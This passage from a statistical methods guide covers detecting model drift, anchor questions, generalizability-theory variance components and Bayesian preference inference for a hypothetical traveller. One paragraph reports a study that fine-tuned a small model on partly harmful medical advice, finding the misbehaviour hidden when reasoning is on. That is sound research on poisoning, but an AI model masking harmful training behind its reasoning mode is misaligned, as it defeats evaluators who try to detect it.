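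Two other chatbots changed during the month. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new interface, where the main sign of the change was a renamed option. Mistral had named the family of models behind the old "Think" mode in its documentation, but did not specify which model the new mode used. After the move, the chatbot's confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 and its comments became three to four times longer. Neither returned to its earlier level.

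Claude Opus 5 was more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14.3% of presidential actions a score of zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days that month before the release of Opus 5.5. It reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout, and Anthropic's published system prompt for the model had not changed since July. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown. Asking a model about itself is an easy check, but it would have revealed only the change in Sonnet, not the one in Opus.

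### Fixed snapshots

It is hard to tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias. Sunkavalli treated several names on Amazon's platform as aliases because they had no date. But Huang (2026) reports in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that Anthropic's documentation describes the undated name for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a fixed snapshot, with weights and configuration that Anthropic does not update. Before starting, an analyst should look up which names are fixed and when the provider plans to retire them. If another company hosts the model, the analyst should check that company's rules too.

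The behaviour of a fixed snapshot can still change. According to Anthropic's documentation, the routing, safety classifiers and sampling software around a model may change and produce "minor differences". Huang found a larger difference while studying yes-no bias in ten models' own judgments of 20 moral dilemmas.

A model with yes-no bias too often gives the same answer when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. It might favour one of the words, favour an option's printed position, or affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these effects by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total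 bias of −0.08, but with neutral labels its tendency to affirm the question was 0.42.

The same tendency could lead a model to answer "yes" to both "Would Ana choose the direct flight?" and "Would Ana choose the one-stop flight?" An open question does not offer the model a yes or a no. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and other models classified the answers. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of them. The median correlation between these decisions and the same models' ratings of each course of action was 0.87.

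Huang's separate measures helped detect drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026. With reasoning off, the order effect roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of changing "approve" to "oppose" was −0.273 in both months, so tracking only that effect would have missed the drift. At the low-effort setting, the model went from writing 279 characters of reasoning to none, and it began refusing two dilemmas about vets.

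The size of the drop in the order effect is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave drops of 41% to 48%. The text accompanying each question was the same in both months except for date and version stamps, which probably mattered little. Huang did not identify which part of the serving software caused the drop.

Client software can add a lot of text to a request. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line client by default added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. An update to such a client could change the prompt even if the model stays the same, so an analyst should call the model directly or keep the client's version fixed.

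*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a more dramatic but less certain change. GPT-4o repeatedly chose the better of two answers while a program learned which of 11 prompting strategies GPT-4o favoured. The main measure was how much learning on text tasks affected what the program then learned on visual tasks. It averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the model's dated snapshot name was the same.

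Liu inferred that a silent update by OpenAI caused the collapse, after ruling out a change in the protocol or the model name. But the requests went through a proxy, an intermediary service that could have passed them to another model or returned faulty answers. The exact zeros in all eight runs are also suspicious, and Liu excluded a different GPT-4o result of zero as a data artefact. On 27 June, the effect was strong again through another service. Liu calls this a replication on the official interface, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one. This episode is weak evidence that the snapshot itself changed, though it is a good reason to avoid proxies.

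### Fixed anchor questions

To detect a change, the analyst first chooses a set of anchor questions and repeats them unchanged at every check. For flights, these could be 100 descriptions of travellers, each with a pair of flights. The analyst saves the full prompts, settings, date and original answers. They do not need to know the true answers, since the purpose is only to detect a change.

Comparing each anchor with itself removes the differences between travellers, so a modest number is often enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the average at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs roughly

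number of anchors = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the changes / shift)²

If the changes in estimated *w* have a standard deviation of $30 across anchors, detecting a $20 shift takes about 18 anchors and detecting a $10 shift takes about 71. Similarly, in Sunkavalli's results, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, took about 100.

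Paraphrases of one anchor do not count as separate anchors, because the answers to them tend to change together. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated all six as one unit in the statistics.

Anchors cannot reveal a change in how a model answers questions unlike them. In Vasilyev's study, Sonnet's average scores changed little for the presidential actions but fell for the reforms, so anchors drawn only from the presidential actions would not have shown the fall. Anchors for Ana should therefore include business travellers and holidaymakers, cheap and expensive flights, and several cases in which the estimate is close to the price difference.

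Periodic checks also cannot detect a change that starts and ends between them. The changes in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lasted only days, so a monthly check could easily have missed both. If the estimates matter, the analyst can include a few anchors in every batch of real questions.

The reasoning setting also matters. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful, then tested its general behaviour. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan deliberately changed the model's own conduct, but the result suggests running the anchors at every reasoning setting the analyst uses.

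### Repeats with the same version

As in a paraphrase test, the analyst also needs to run the anchors twice on the same version with nothing changed. The difference between the two runs is the null, the amount of change to expect by chance.

How often a model's answers change without an update varies a lot between models. Huang repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks and found that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. If 10% of answers about travellers changed after an update, that would be strong evidence that the update had an effect on a Claude model, but no evidence of an effect on the GPT model.

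With the null, the analyst can also detect changes that cancel out on average. Suppose an update raises the estimate of *w* by $20 for half of the travellers and lowers it by $20 for the rest, so that the average change is zero. If single answers have a standard deviation of $20 and the analyst averages five calls per anchor, the mean absolute difference per anchor will be about $10 between two runs of the same version and about $21 between a run before the update and one after it.

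The two runs must match in everything except what the analyst wants to test. In Vasilyev's study, both runs on a given day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed from day to day. On the 11-point scale for presidential actions, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order was the most likely cause, since one day of news could hardly matter. Excluding Mistral, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days. An analyst who ignored the change in order would have mistaken most of the total increase for drift.

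If the anchors show no significant change, the analyst should still report how large a change could have gone undetected, as Kaplan recommends. Suppose the average estimate of *w* rises by $2, with a 95% interval from −$5 to $9. A rise of $9 is still possible and would reverse the prediction for a traveller whose estimate had been $105.

Repeated runs cannot show why answers changed or detect any change made before the first run. If the provider had already altered the model by then, the analyst's baseline is the altered version.

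### An overlap period with both versions

When a new model version is released, the analyst can run both versions for a while, on real cases as well as anchors, to separate changes in the model from changes in people's preferences.

Suppose an airline estimates its customers' average *w* every quarter from their latest bookings. The old model version gave $120 in June. In September, the airline runs both versions, and the old one gives $125 while the new one gives $155. Of the apparent $35 rise, $5 comes from a change in the customers and $30 from the change of version. Had the airline run only the new version in September, it might have concluded that its customers had become much more willing to pay for direct flights. The calculation assumes that the old version did not drift over the summer, which the anchors can help to check.

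An overlap between model versions has to begin before the old one becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli planned to score English essays after the Portuguese ones, but between the two stages the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 as a legacy model. The requests for all 12 essays set aside for checking the model were then refused, so Sunkavalli could not compare Sonnet 4 with its successor in English.

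If a provider redirects an alias or changes how it serves a snapshot, the analyst usually has no period in which to observe both the old and the new behaviour. The saved answers to the anchors are then the only record of the old behaviour.

An overlap can show that the two versions disagree, but not which is more accurate. For example, if the old version estimates Ana's *w* at $95 and the new one estimates it at $125, they predict different flight choices.

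### Re-estimating corrections

A correction estimated on the old version may be wrong for the new one. In Ana's case, the model's preference for the direct flight was 0.49 in log-odds, and coming first added 0.90. Suppose an update halves this effect to 0.45, which is proportionally similar to the drop Huang observed. With the direct flight first, the model now gives log-odds of 0.94. An analyst who still subtracts 0.90 gets 0.04, or a probability of 0.51, instead of the correct 0.62.

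Counterbalancing every question avoids this error, because it measures the order effect again each time, but PriDe needs a new sample for each version.

Correcting a model's answers to match people's answers requires human data. Sunkavalli simulated a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for scoring essays while its students' writing stayed the same. Average scores appeared to fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Correcting each version separately with 100 human-scored essays removed the fall on average and left an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

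This kind of correction removes the average difference between model and human scores, but not disagreements about particular essays. Across all the models, it reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. A correction also may not carry over to a different task. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed how harshly some models graded by up to 0.79 standard deviations. Similarly, an offset estimated from short domestic flights might be unreliable for a long-haul trip, and anchors taken only from domestic flights would not reveal the problem.

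### Archived open weights

The most reliable way to keep a version is to download an open-weight model and save the files. A provider cannot replace or retire a saved copy, so the analyst can use it years later to rerun an estimate or to run the old and new models on the same data.

The analyst has to run the copy too, because using open weights through a hosting company does not give the same protection. Sunkavalli reached the two Llama models through Amazon's platform, so even that comparison could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving software. Compressing the weights to save memory, or processing requests in different batches, can also change the answers. The archive should therefore include the software, its settings and a description of the hardware, along with the anchors and their answers. Rerunning the anchors will show whether the copy's behavior has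 changed.

A stable copy can still become less accurate. If airlines start charging for hand luggage, Ana may see the two flights differently, but a model trained before the change will not account for the new fees unless the analyst adds them to the prompt. Its answers to the anchors will stay the same, so the check will not detect the loss of accuracy.

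## Measuring how much each source of variation matters

Cummins's wide range of results shows that the choice of configuration matters, but not which part of the configuration matters most. An analyst limited to 100 calls about Ana needs to know whether to use them on more wordings, more models or more replicates. That depends on the variance components, the amounts of variation in the answers that come from each source.

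### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the analyst asks about every item under every wording, order and model, and repeats each combination several times. An item is one thing to estimate, such as a traveller's choice between two flights. With 50 travellers, five wordings, both orders of the flights, four models and five replicates, the design takes 50 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 10,000 calls.

Crossing matters because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose two models estimate the probability that Ana would take the direct flight, under two wordings:

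| | "Which flight would Ana choose?" | "Which flight would Ana pick?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both wordings average 0.60, so wording has no overall effect. But wording and model interact: changing "choose" to "pick" lowers Model 1's estimate by 0.10 and raises Model 2's by the same amount. An analyst who tried both wordings on Model 1 alone would conclude that "pick" lowers the estimate. An analyst who gave "choose" to Model 1 and "pick" to Model 2 could not tell whether the wording or the model caused the difference.

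Replicates are necessary to separate interactions from random variation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 people with two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. Each of the 14,400 combinations had only one score, so an interaction among all four factors can't be distinguished from random error. If the analyst makes at least two identical calls for each combination, the differences between their results show how much of the variation is random.

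### Random and fixed factors

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a standard way to analyse such designs. It treats each measurement as one of many that the analyst could equally well have made. An estimate for Ana is dependable if other acceptable wordings, models and calls would have given nearly the same number.

A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger set. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both its writing tasks and its raters as random because its results are meant to generalise beyond the ones it used. A factor is fixed if the analyst cares only about the levels in the design. Wording is usually random because the analyst is rarely interested in only the paraphrases tested. The order of two flights is fixed because there are only two orders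 and the analyst can use both.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. It also treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose.

As with wording effects, whether differences between models count as error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Ana's preference doesn't depend on which model the analyst asks, so an analyst estimating it should count the spread between models as error, even if they didn't choose the models at random.

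### Total evaluation error

Messing calls his framework "total evaluation error". It uses a mixed-effects model, meaning a statistical model with both fixed and random factors, and splits each answer into a sum:

answer = overall average + item + wording + temperature + model + (item × wording) + (item × temperature) + (wording × temperature) + (item × model) + (wording × model) + remaining interactions + replicate error

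Each term after the average is a deviation. The wording term is how much a wording raises or lowers answers on average, and the item × wording term is the extra deviation when that wording is used with a particular item. For a single traveller, the wording and model terms and their interactions make up most of *c*, the deviation specific to one configuration, and *e* is the replicate error.

The model assumes that the random terms are independent, so their variances add. Suppose the analyst averages over *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* models and *R* replicates of each combination, all at one temperature. Writing σ² for a variance component, the variance of the average is

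σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(model)/*M*

+ σ²(item × wording)/(*NV*) + σ²(item × model)/(*NM*) + σ²(wording × model)/(*VM*)

+ σ²(item × temperature)/*N* + σ²(wording × temperature)/*V*

+ σ²(remaining interactions)/(*NVM*) + σ²(replicate)/(*NVMR*)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws of it in the average, so raising *R* still shrinks only the last term.

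Messing treats models as fixed but still includes the model term, so that the interval allows for the choice of models. If the analyst cares only about the average of the models in the study, the interval is too wide. In Messing's simulations of that case, 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

### One hundred calls about Ana

Suppose each call, made at the same temperature, returns a stated probability that Ana would take the direct flight. Ana is the only item, so the item terms drop out. The invented standard deviations are 0.06 for wording, 0.10 for model, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.20 for replicates.

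An analyst who sends one wording to one model 100 times might calculate a standard error of 0.20/√100 = 0.02. This naive figure includes only the variation between replicates. The full standard error is

√(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.20²/100) = 0.13

If the answers average 0.65, the naive 95% interval is 0.61 to 0.69, and the full one is 0.40 to 0.90. The naive interval seems to show which flight the models favour for her, but the full interval includes 0.5, so the question is still open.

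The analyst could instead use five wordings, four models and five replicates of each combination, which also takes 100 calls. The standard error is then

√(0.06²/5 + 0.10²/4 + 0.05²/20 + 0.20²/100) = 0.06

The same formula gives the standard error for other designs:

| Wordings × models × replicates | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 100 | 100 | 0.128 |
| 20 × 1 × 5 | 100 | 0.103 |
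| 1 × 4 × 25 | 100 | 0.084 |
| 5 × 4 × 5 | 100 | 0.061 |
| 5 × 4 × 1 | 20 | 0.073 |
| 5 × 4 × 50 | 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 10 × 10 × 1 | 100 | 0.042 |

Replicates have the largest standard deviation in this example, but adding more of them helps least once the design has several wordings and models. Adding replicates to go from 100 calls to 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.061 to 0.058. Twenty calls spread over five wordings and four models give a much smaller standard error than 100 calls to a single configuration.

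The 20 combinations of wording and model are not independent, because a model that gives high estimates for Ana raises five of them at once. Twenty independent configurations, each with its own wording and model, would lower the standard error to about 0.035 with the same 100 calls.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

The analyst has to estimate the components from a small crossed pilot, which generalizability theory calls a G-study. The analyst then puts the estimates into the formula to project the standard error for other values of *N*, *V*, *M* and *R*, a step called a D-study, or decision study.

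The standard deviation of the wording averages would overestimate the wording component. In the 5 × 4 × 5 design, each wording's average comes from 20 calls and still contains some interaction and replicate variation. The expected variance of these averages is 0.06² + 0.05²/4 + 0.20²/20, which gives a standard deviation of 0.079 instead of 0.06. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI models, describes the same inflation in estimates of models' abilities, which spread out more than the true values because they are noisy.

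The analyst therefore has to subtract the contribution of the other sources. Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate for a small component, which analysts by convention set to zero. Statistical software can instead estimate all the components together, usually by restricted maximum likelihood.

Projections can save a lot of calls. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, where he could check estimated scores against an answer key. Asking every question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on projections from a pilot with 30 questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, includes a similar projection meant to show whether an audit needs more repeated calls, more models or both.

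### Judges of safety

Messing's clearest example of the model contributing a large share of the variation comes from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses to hazardous requests are safe. He had three models judge 141 responses from four other models, using several wordings of the instructions and repeated calls. The judges rated text, so the study does not measure predictions about a person's preferences.

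| Source | Share of the variance of the average rating |
|---|---|
| Judge model | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |
| Replicates | Under 0.5% |

The judges agreed on most responses, 94% of which were safe, and the variance came mainly from the few borderline cases. Replicates varied a lot for individual responses, but averaging over thousands of calls nearly eliminated this variation.

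Wording still matters here, because rewording the instructions moved different judges in different directions, as in the table about Ana above. The wording × judge share measures this effect. An analyst with only one judge would see all of it, but most of it should cancel in an average over several judges.

In the projection, adding judges and wordings reduced the standard error more efficiently than adding replicates. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgements. Using three judges, five wordings and eight replicates would require 120 times as many judgements as one judge and one wording, but would reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

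### Intervals that get worse with more data

In a second study, Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models compared the answers using five wordings. He built naive 95% intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. The share that did was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. For intervals that included all the components, it stayed at 95% or above.

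The same thing can happen with a silicon sample. Suppose about half of the simulated travellers choose the direct flight, and the choice of configuration shifts that share up or down with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. With 100 travellers, the sampling error is 5 points, so the shift hardly matters and a naive 95% interval has about 94% coverage. With 2,000 travellers, the sampling error is 1.1 points and coverage falls to 78%. With 10,000, coverage is only 49%, because the interval has narrowed around the share from one configuration.

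Averaging over judges and wordings also improved agreement with individual human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly. So at least some of the variation that averaging removed was error in judging what people preferred. The judges had no description of the voters, so this is still far from predicting Ana's choice.

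### Why wording looks large in one study and small in another

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a very different conclusion about prompts. They altered exam questions without changing the correct answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, quotation marks or a persona. They then split the variance in whether a model answered correctly into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

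On MMLU, this prompt share was over half. Messing also used MMLU, but his wording terms together contributed only 2.7%.

The gap exists partly because the two studies varied different things. Messing used four versions of the instructions, all asking for the same answer format, while Romanou and colleagues included damaged text. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst alteration of words or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4.

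The percentages also describe different totals. Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of single answers, whereas Messing divided up the variance of an average over 200 questions. If a new wording makes a model miss one question and get another right, both changes add to the variance of single answers but cancel in the average. If the question and question × wording components are equal, averaging over 200 questions and four wordings divides the first by 200 and the second by 800, so their shares become 80% and 20%.

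Romanou and colleagues also called the model only once for each version, so their prompt share includes random variation and is an upper bound. Wording does have some effect of its own, though. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared five wordings with five samples of one wording. Varying the wording lowered the share of questions that models answered reliably by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 11 of 12 tests.

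### When the model is the largest source

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The models scored each transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and the integrity of the company's culture. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models generally scoring higher than others, and 32.2% came from differences between models that varied from transcript to transcript. Together, the last two parts, which depend on the model, made up 65.6% of the variance.

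The study used one fixed prompt for each measure, so it could not detect any effect of the prompt's wording. Because each combination has only one score, the last part also includes any random variation.

The shares varied widely even within this study. Transcripts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment, 13% in integrity and 4% in the proportion of specific words, such as names and dates. The last measure had the most explicit scoring rule, but the models were bad at counting words. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Asking models to do arithmetic can therefore add variance between models that has little to do with judgement.

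Averaging over the seven models helped more with rankings than with levels. The generalizability coefficient measures how dependably an average ranks the transcripts:

transcript variance / (transcript variance + remaining variance / 7)

A stricter coefficient, for the dependability of the score itself, also counts the general differences between models:

transcript variance / (transcript variance + model variance / 7 + remaining variance / 7)

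The coefficient for ranking people averaged 0.84 across the 13 measures, and the stricter coefficient, which also requires the right level, averaged 0.72. For the uncertainty measure, they were 0.90 and 0.65. A company that wants to find the 100 travellers most averse to stops needs only the ranking. Predicting whether Ana will pay $110 to avoid a stop requires the right level of aversion, so the analyst should use the stricter coefficient.

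### What counts as signal

The same source of variation can be error in one study and the object of interest in another. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey to compare the models' own answers. It therefore treated variation between models as signal and variation across wordings and replicates as noise. The noise was larger than the signal for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that gave usable results.

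For predictions about Ana, the spread between models would be noise as well. The noise also differed between closely related models queried in the same way, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.14 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-4o mini.

The ranking of sources can change with the quality being measured, even within one dataset. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) scored models' output for originality and fluency. Prompts accounted for 36.43% of the variance in originality, and variation between repeated outputs from the same model accounted for 10.56%. For fluency, the shares were 4.22% and 33.70%.

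These studies don't establish a general ranking of the sources of variation. Each source's share depends on how much the sampled wordings and models differ, what the models judge, and whether the total variation is that of single answers or of an average. None of the studies had models predict a described person's preferences, so an analyst can't apply their percentages to Ana and needs a pilot with similar travellers and flights.

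### Too few models

A pilot with four models gives only a rough idea of how much models differ. If the four averages have a standard deviation of 0.11, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.06 to 0.41. If the analyst knew the components exactly, the 5 × 4 × 5 design for Ana would have an interval of 0.53 to 0.77 around an average of 0.65. If the analyst had to estimate them from the same 100 calls, the usual correction would widen the interval to about 0.48 to 0.82, wide enough to include an even chance (0.5).

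*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used data from five models to estimate a generalizability coefficient for differences in their safety scores. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879. This interval is so wide that the measurement could be almost useless for telling the models apart or quite good at it.

A small design can also produce a positive component by chance. To account for this, Hung simulated studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences and the prompt format had no effect. The share of variation attributed to format in these simulations is a baseline, and only a share well above it is evidence of a real effect.

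### Prompts that are not interchangeable

The formula treats the wordings as interchangeable draws from one set, all asking for the same thing in the same format, so one faulty prompt can badly distort the estimate. Messing's fifth MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. He excluded that prompt. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

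Treating prompts that share parts as independent draws can overstate how well a result generalizes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of classifiers that read models' internal activity, combined two sets of six parts to make 36 prompts. Treating these as 36 separate draws gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.629, but accounting for the shared parts reduced it to 0.257. Similarly, an analyst who combines three descriptions of Ana with four ways of asking the question gets 12 prompts, but only three draws of the description and four of the question wording.

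### Models that share errors

Differences between models reveal only the errors that the models don't all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of expert observers. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. Neither giving more weight to models that knew more about teaching nor using only unanimous ratings improved the match, and both often made it worse.

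Hardy and Kim then divided the variance in the models' errors by source. The choice of model accounted for about 7% and the choice of prompt for about 2%, but the interval for prompts ran from 0% to 58%, so the effect of prompts could still be large.

The standard error of 0.06 for the crossed design about Ana does not include *s*, the error that the models share.

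## Computing a posterior for one person's preferences

A standard error of 0.06 measures how precisely an analyst knows the models' average answer about Ana. To state a probability about Ana herself, the analyst needs a posterior for *w*, the most Ana would pay to avoid a stop. A language model can help compute it in several ways, but the analyst needs to treat the model's answers differently from Ana's own choices.

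### Updating on Ana's choices

Most work in this area represents preferences as weights. A flight's utility, for example, is the sum of its features, such as price, duration and stops, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. If the analyst measures utility in dollars and considers only price and stops, the only unknown is *w*, the weight on stops.

The analyst also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each choice for every possible *w*. A common option is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in utility. If the direct flight costs *d* dollars more than the one-stop, then

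P(direct | *w*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* − *d*)/40))

The 40 is an assumption about how erratic Ana's choices are. It means she takes the better flight 73% of the time when it is $40 better, and 92% of the time when it is $100 better.

Suppose *w* is $50, $90, $130 or $170, each equally likely before the analyst knows anything about Ana. On one trip, she paid $80 extra for a direct flight. On the next, she took a one-stop flight that saved her $140. After each choice, the analyst multiplies the probability of each value of *w* by the likelihood of that choice given that value, then rescales the results to sum to one.

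| *w* | Prior | After paying $80 extra for direct | After also taking a one-stop to save $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| $90 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| $130 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $170 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Above $110 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

For her next trip, where the direct flight costs $110 more, the probability that she prefers the direct flight rises to 0.66 after the first choice. The probability that she would book it is only 0.58, because the likelihood allows for choices that go against her preference. The second choice brings both probabilities back to 0.50, but the posterior is now narrower than the prior.

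The calculation assumes that *w* was the same on both trips. If Ana's employer paid for the first flight, that choice is weak evidence of what she would pay herself.

### Asking a model for the posterior

The analyst could skip the calculation, put Ana's choices in a prompt and ask a language model for the probabilities. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on problems with a known correct posterior. It used seven older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and rotated the answer options to cancel position bias.

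In one problem, the models estimated the probability that a biased coin would land heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability after 75 heads in 100 flips is 76/102, or about 0.75. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models' estimates also depended on whether the flips arrived one per message or all in one prompt, although the correct answer is the same either way.

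A second problem was closer to preference inference. Each model saw 50 film ratings by a simulated user, with the titles removed, and had to infer which of four types of user had produced them and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored both answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match with the correct posterior and 100 is no overlap.

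Qwen 2.5 32B was closer to the correct posterior than Qwen 2.5 3B on the type of user (a distance of 47 compared with 61) but much further from it on the rating (66 compared with 37). So a larger model can be better at working out what someone is like but worse at predicting what they will choose. Some distance was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the correct posterior used the full distribution of ratings.

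*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness when models predicted flight choices in the task with five rounds of three flights. The 624 simulated users each had a positive, negative or zero weight on each feature of a flight. After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of flights. Most models improved little after the first round. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58% correct, and people given the same task rose from 39% to 47%. The Bayesian Assistant, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, rose from 58% to 81%.

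Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that did this with Ana would predict that she would choose the cheaper one-stop flight, no matter how many direct flights she had booked.

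### Leaving the arithmetic to a Bayesian model

A language model can instead supply the parts that are hard to write by hand, while ordinary software does the updating. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system of this kind for recommending news articles.

In OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN gives each feature a weight with a prior centred on zero, which is wider for higher-ranked features. The ranking affects how much readers are expected to differ on a feature, but not whether a reader is expected to like or dislike it. OPEN then chooses two feature combinations to compare, and GPT-4 turns them into a question with example articles. After the reader answers, OPEN updates the distribution over the weights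 using a Bradley–Terry likelihood. An exact update is too hard to compute, so OPEN approximates it with a large sample of possible weights, giving more influence to those that fit the reader's answer.

The researchers tested OPEN on real people, about 40 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then made 15 choices, each between two New York Times articles. The score was the gain in accuracy over the level before the first question, summed over the conversation, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

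OPEN scored highest. GPT-4 did worse than the Bayesian model when it had to predict the choices from the same questions and answers. This comparison is the most useful because only the method of prediction changed. OPEN's questions also led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without it. But the Bayesian part needed GPT-4 too, since predictions got worse when participants had to interpret the raw feature combinations themselves.

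The score does not show which method was most accurate in the end, since a method that starts out worse has more room to improve. The study also covered only one type of choice, but it is still better evidence about people than the simulations are. Participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned, so Ana's statement that price matters most to her may not be a good guide to *w*.

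*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role and does not need a list of features. For film recommendations, each hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's tastes, and the model estimates how likely a person with those tastes is to give each answer to a question.

BED-LLM checks every hypothesis the model proposes against each previous answer and discards any that make one of those answers too improbable. This check is needed because even GPT-4o, when asked for new hypotheses after each answer, often proposed some that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon. In a guessing game about animals, GPT-4o found the right animal 93% of the time with this filter and 25% without it.

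BED-LLM's recommendations to 200 simulated film-goers got better ratings than those from simple prompting, although the model playing the film-goer also gave the ratings. The gains were clearest when the models asking and answering the questions came from different families.

BED-LLM's list of surviving hypotheses is useful for choosing questions but is not an accurate posterior, because every hypothesis that passes the filter gets equal weight. If two descriptions of Ana both passed, but her answers were three times as probable under one as under the other, the system would still treat the two as equally likely.

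Choudhury and colleagues also point out that a language model's probabilities are generally inconsistent. The posterior implied by the model's prior and likelihood can differ from the one it gives when asked directly. An analyst therefore has to decide which quantities to take from the model, and simpler ones are usually safer. For example, the probability that someone with a *w* of $130 would pay $80 to avoid a stop is easier to check than a distribution over everything Ana might want.

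### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

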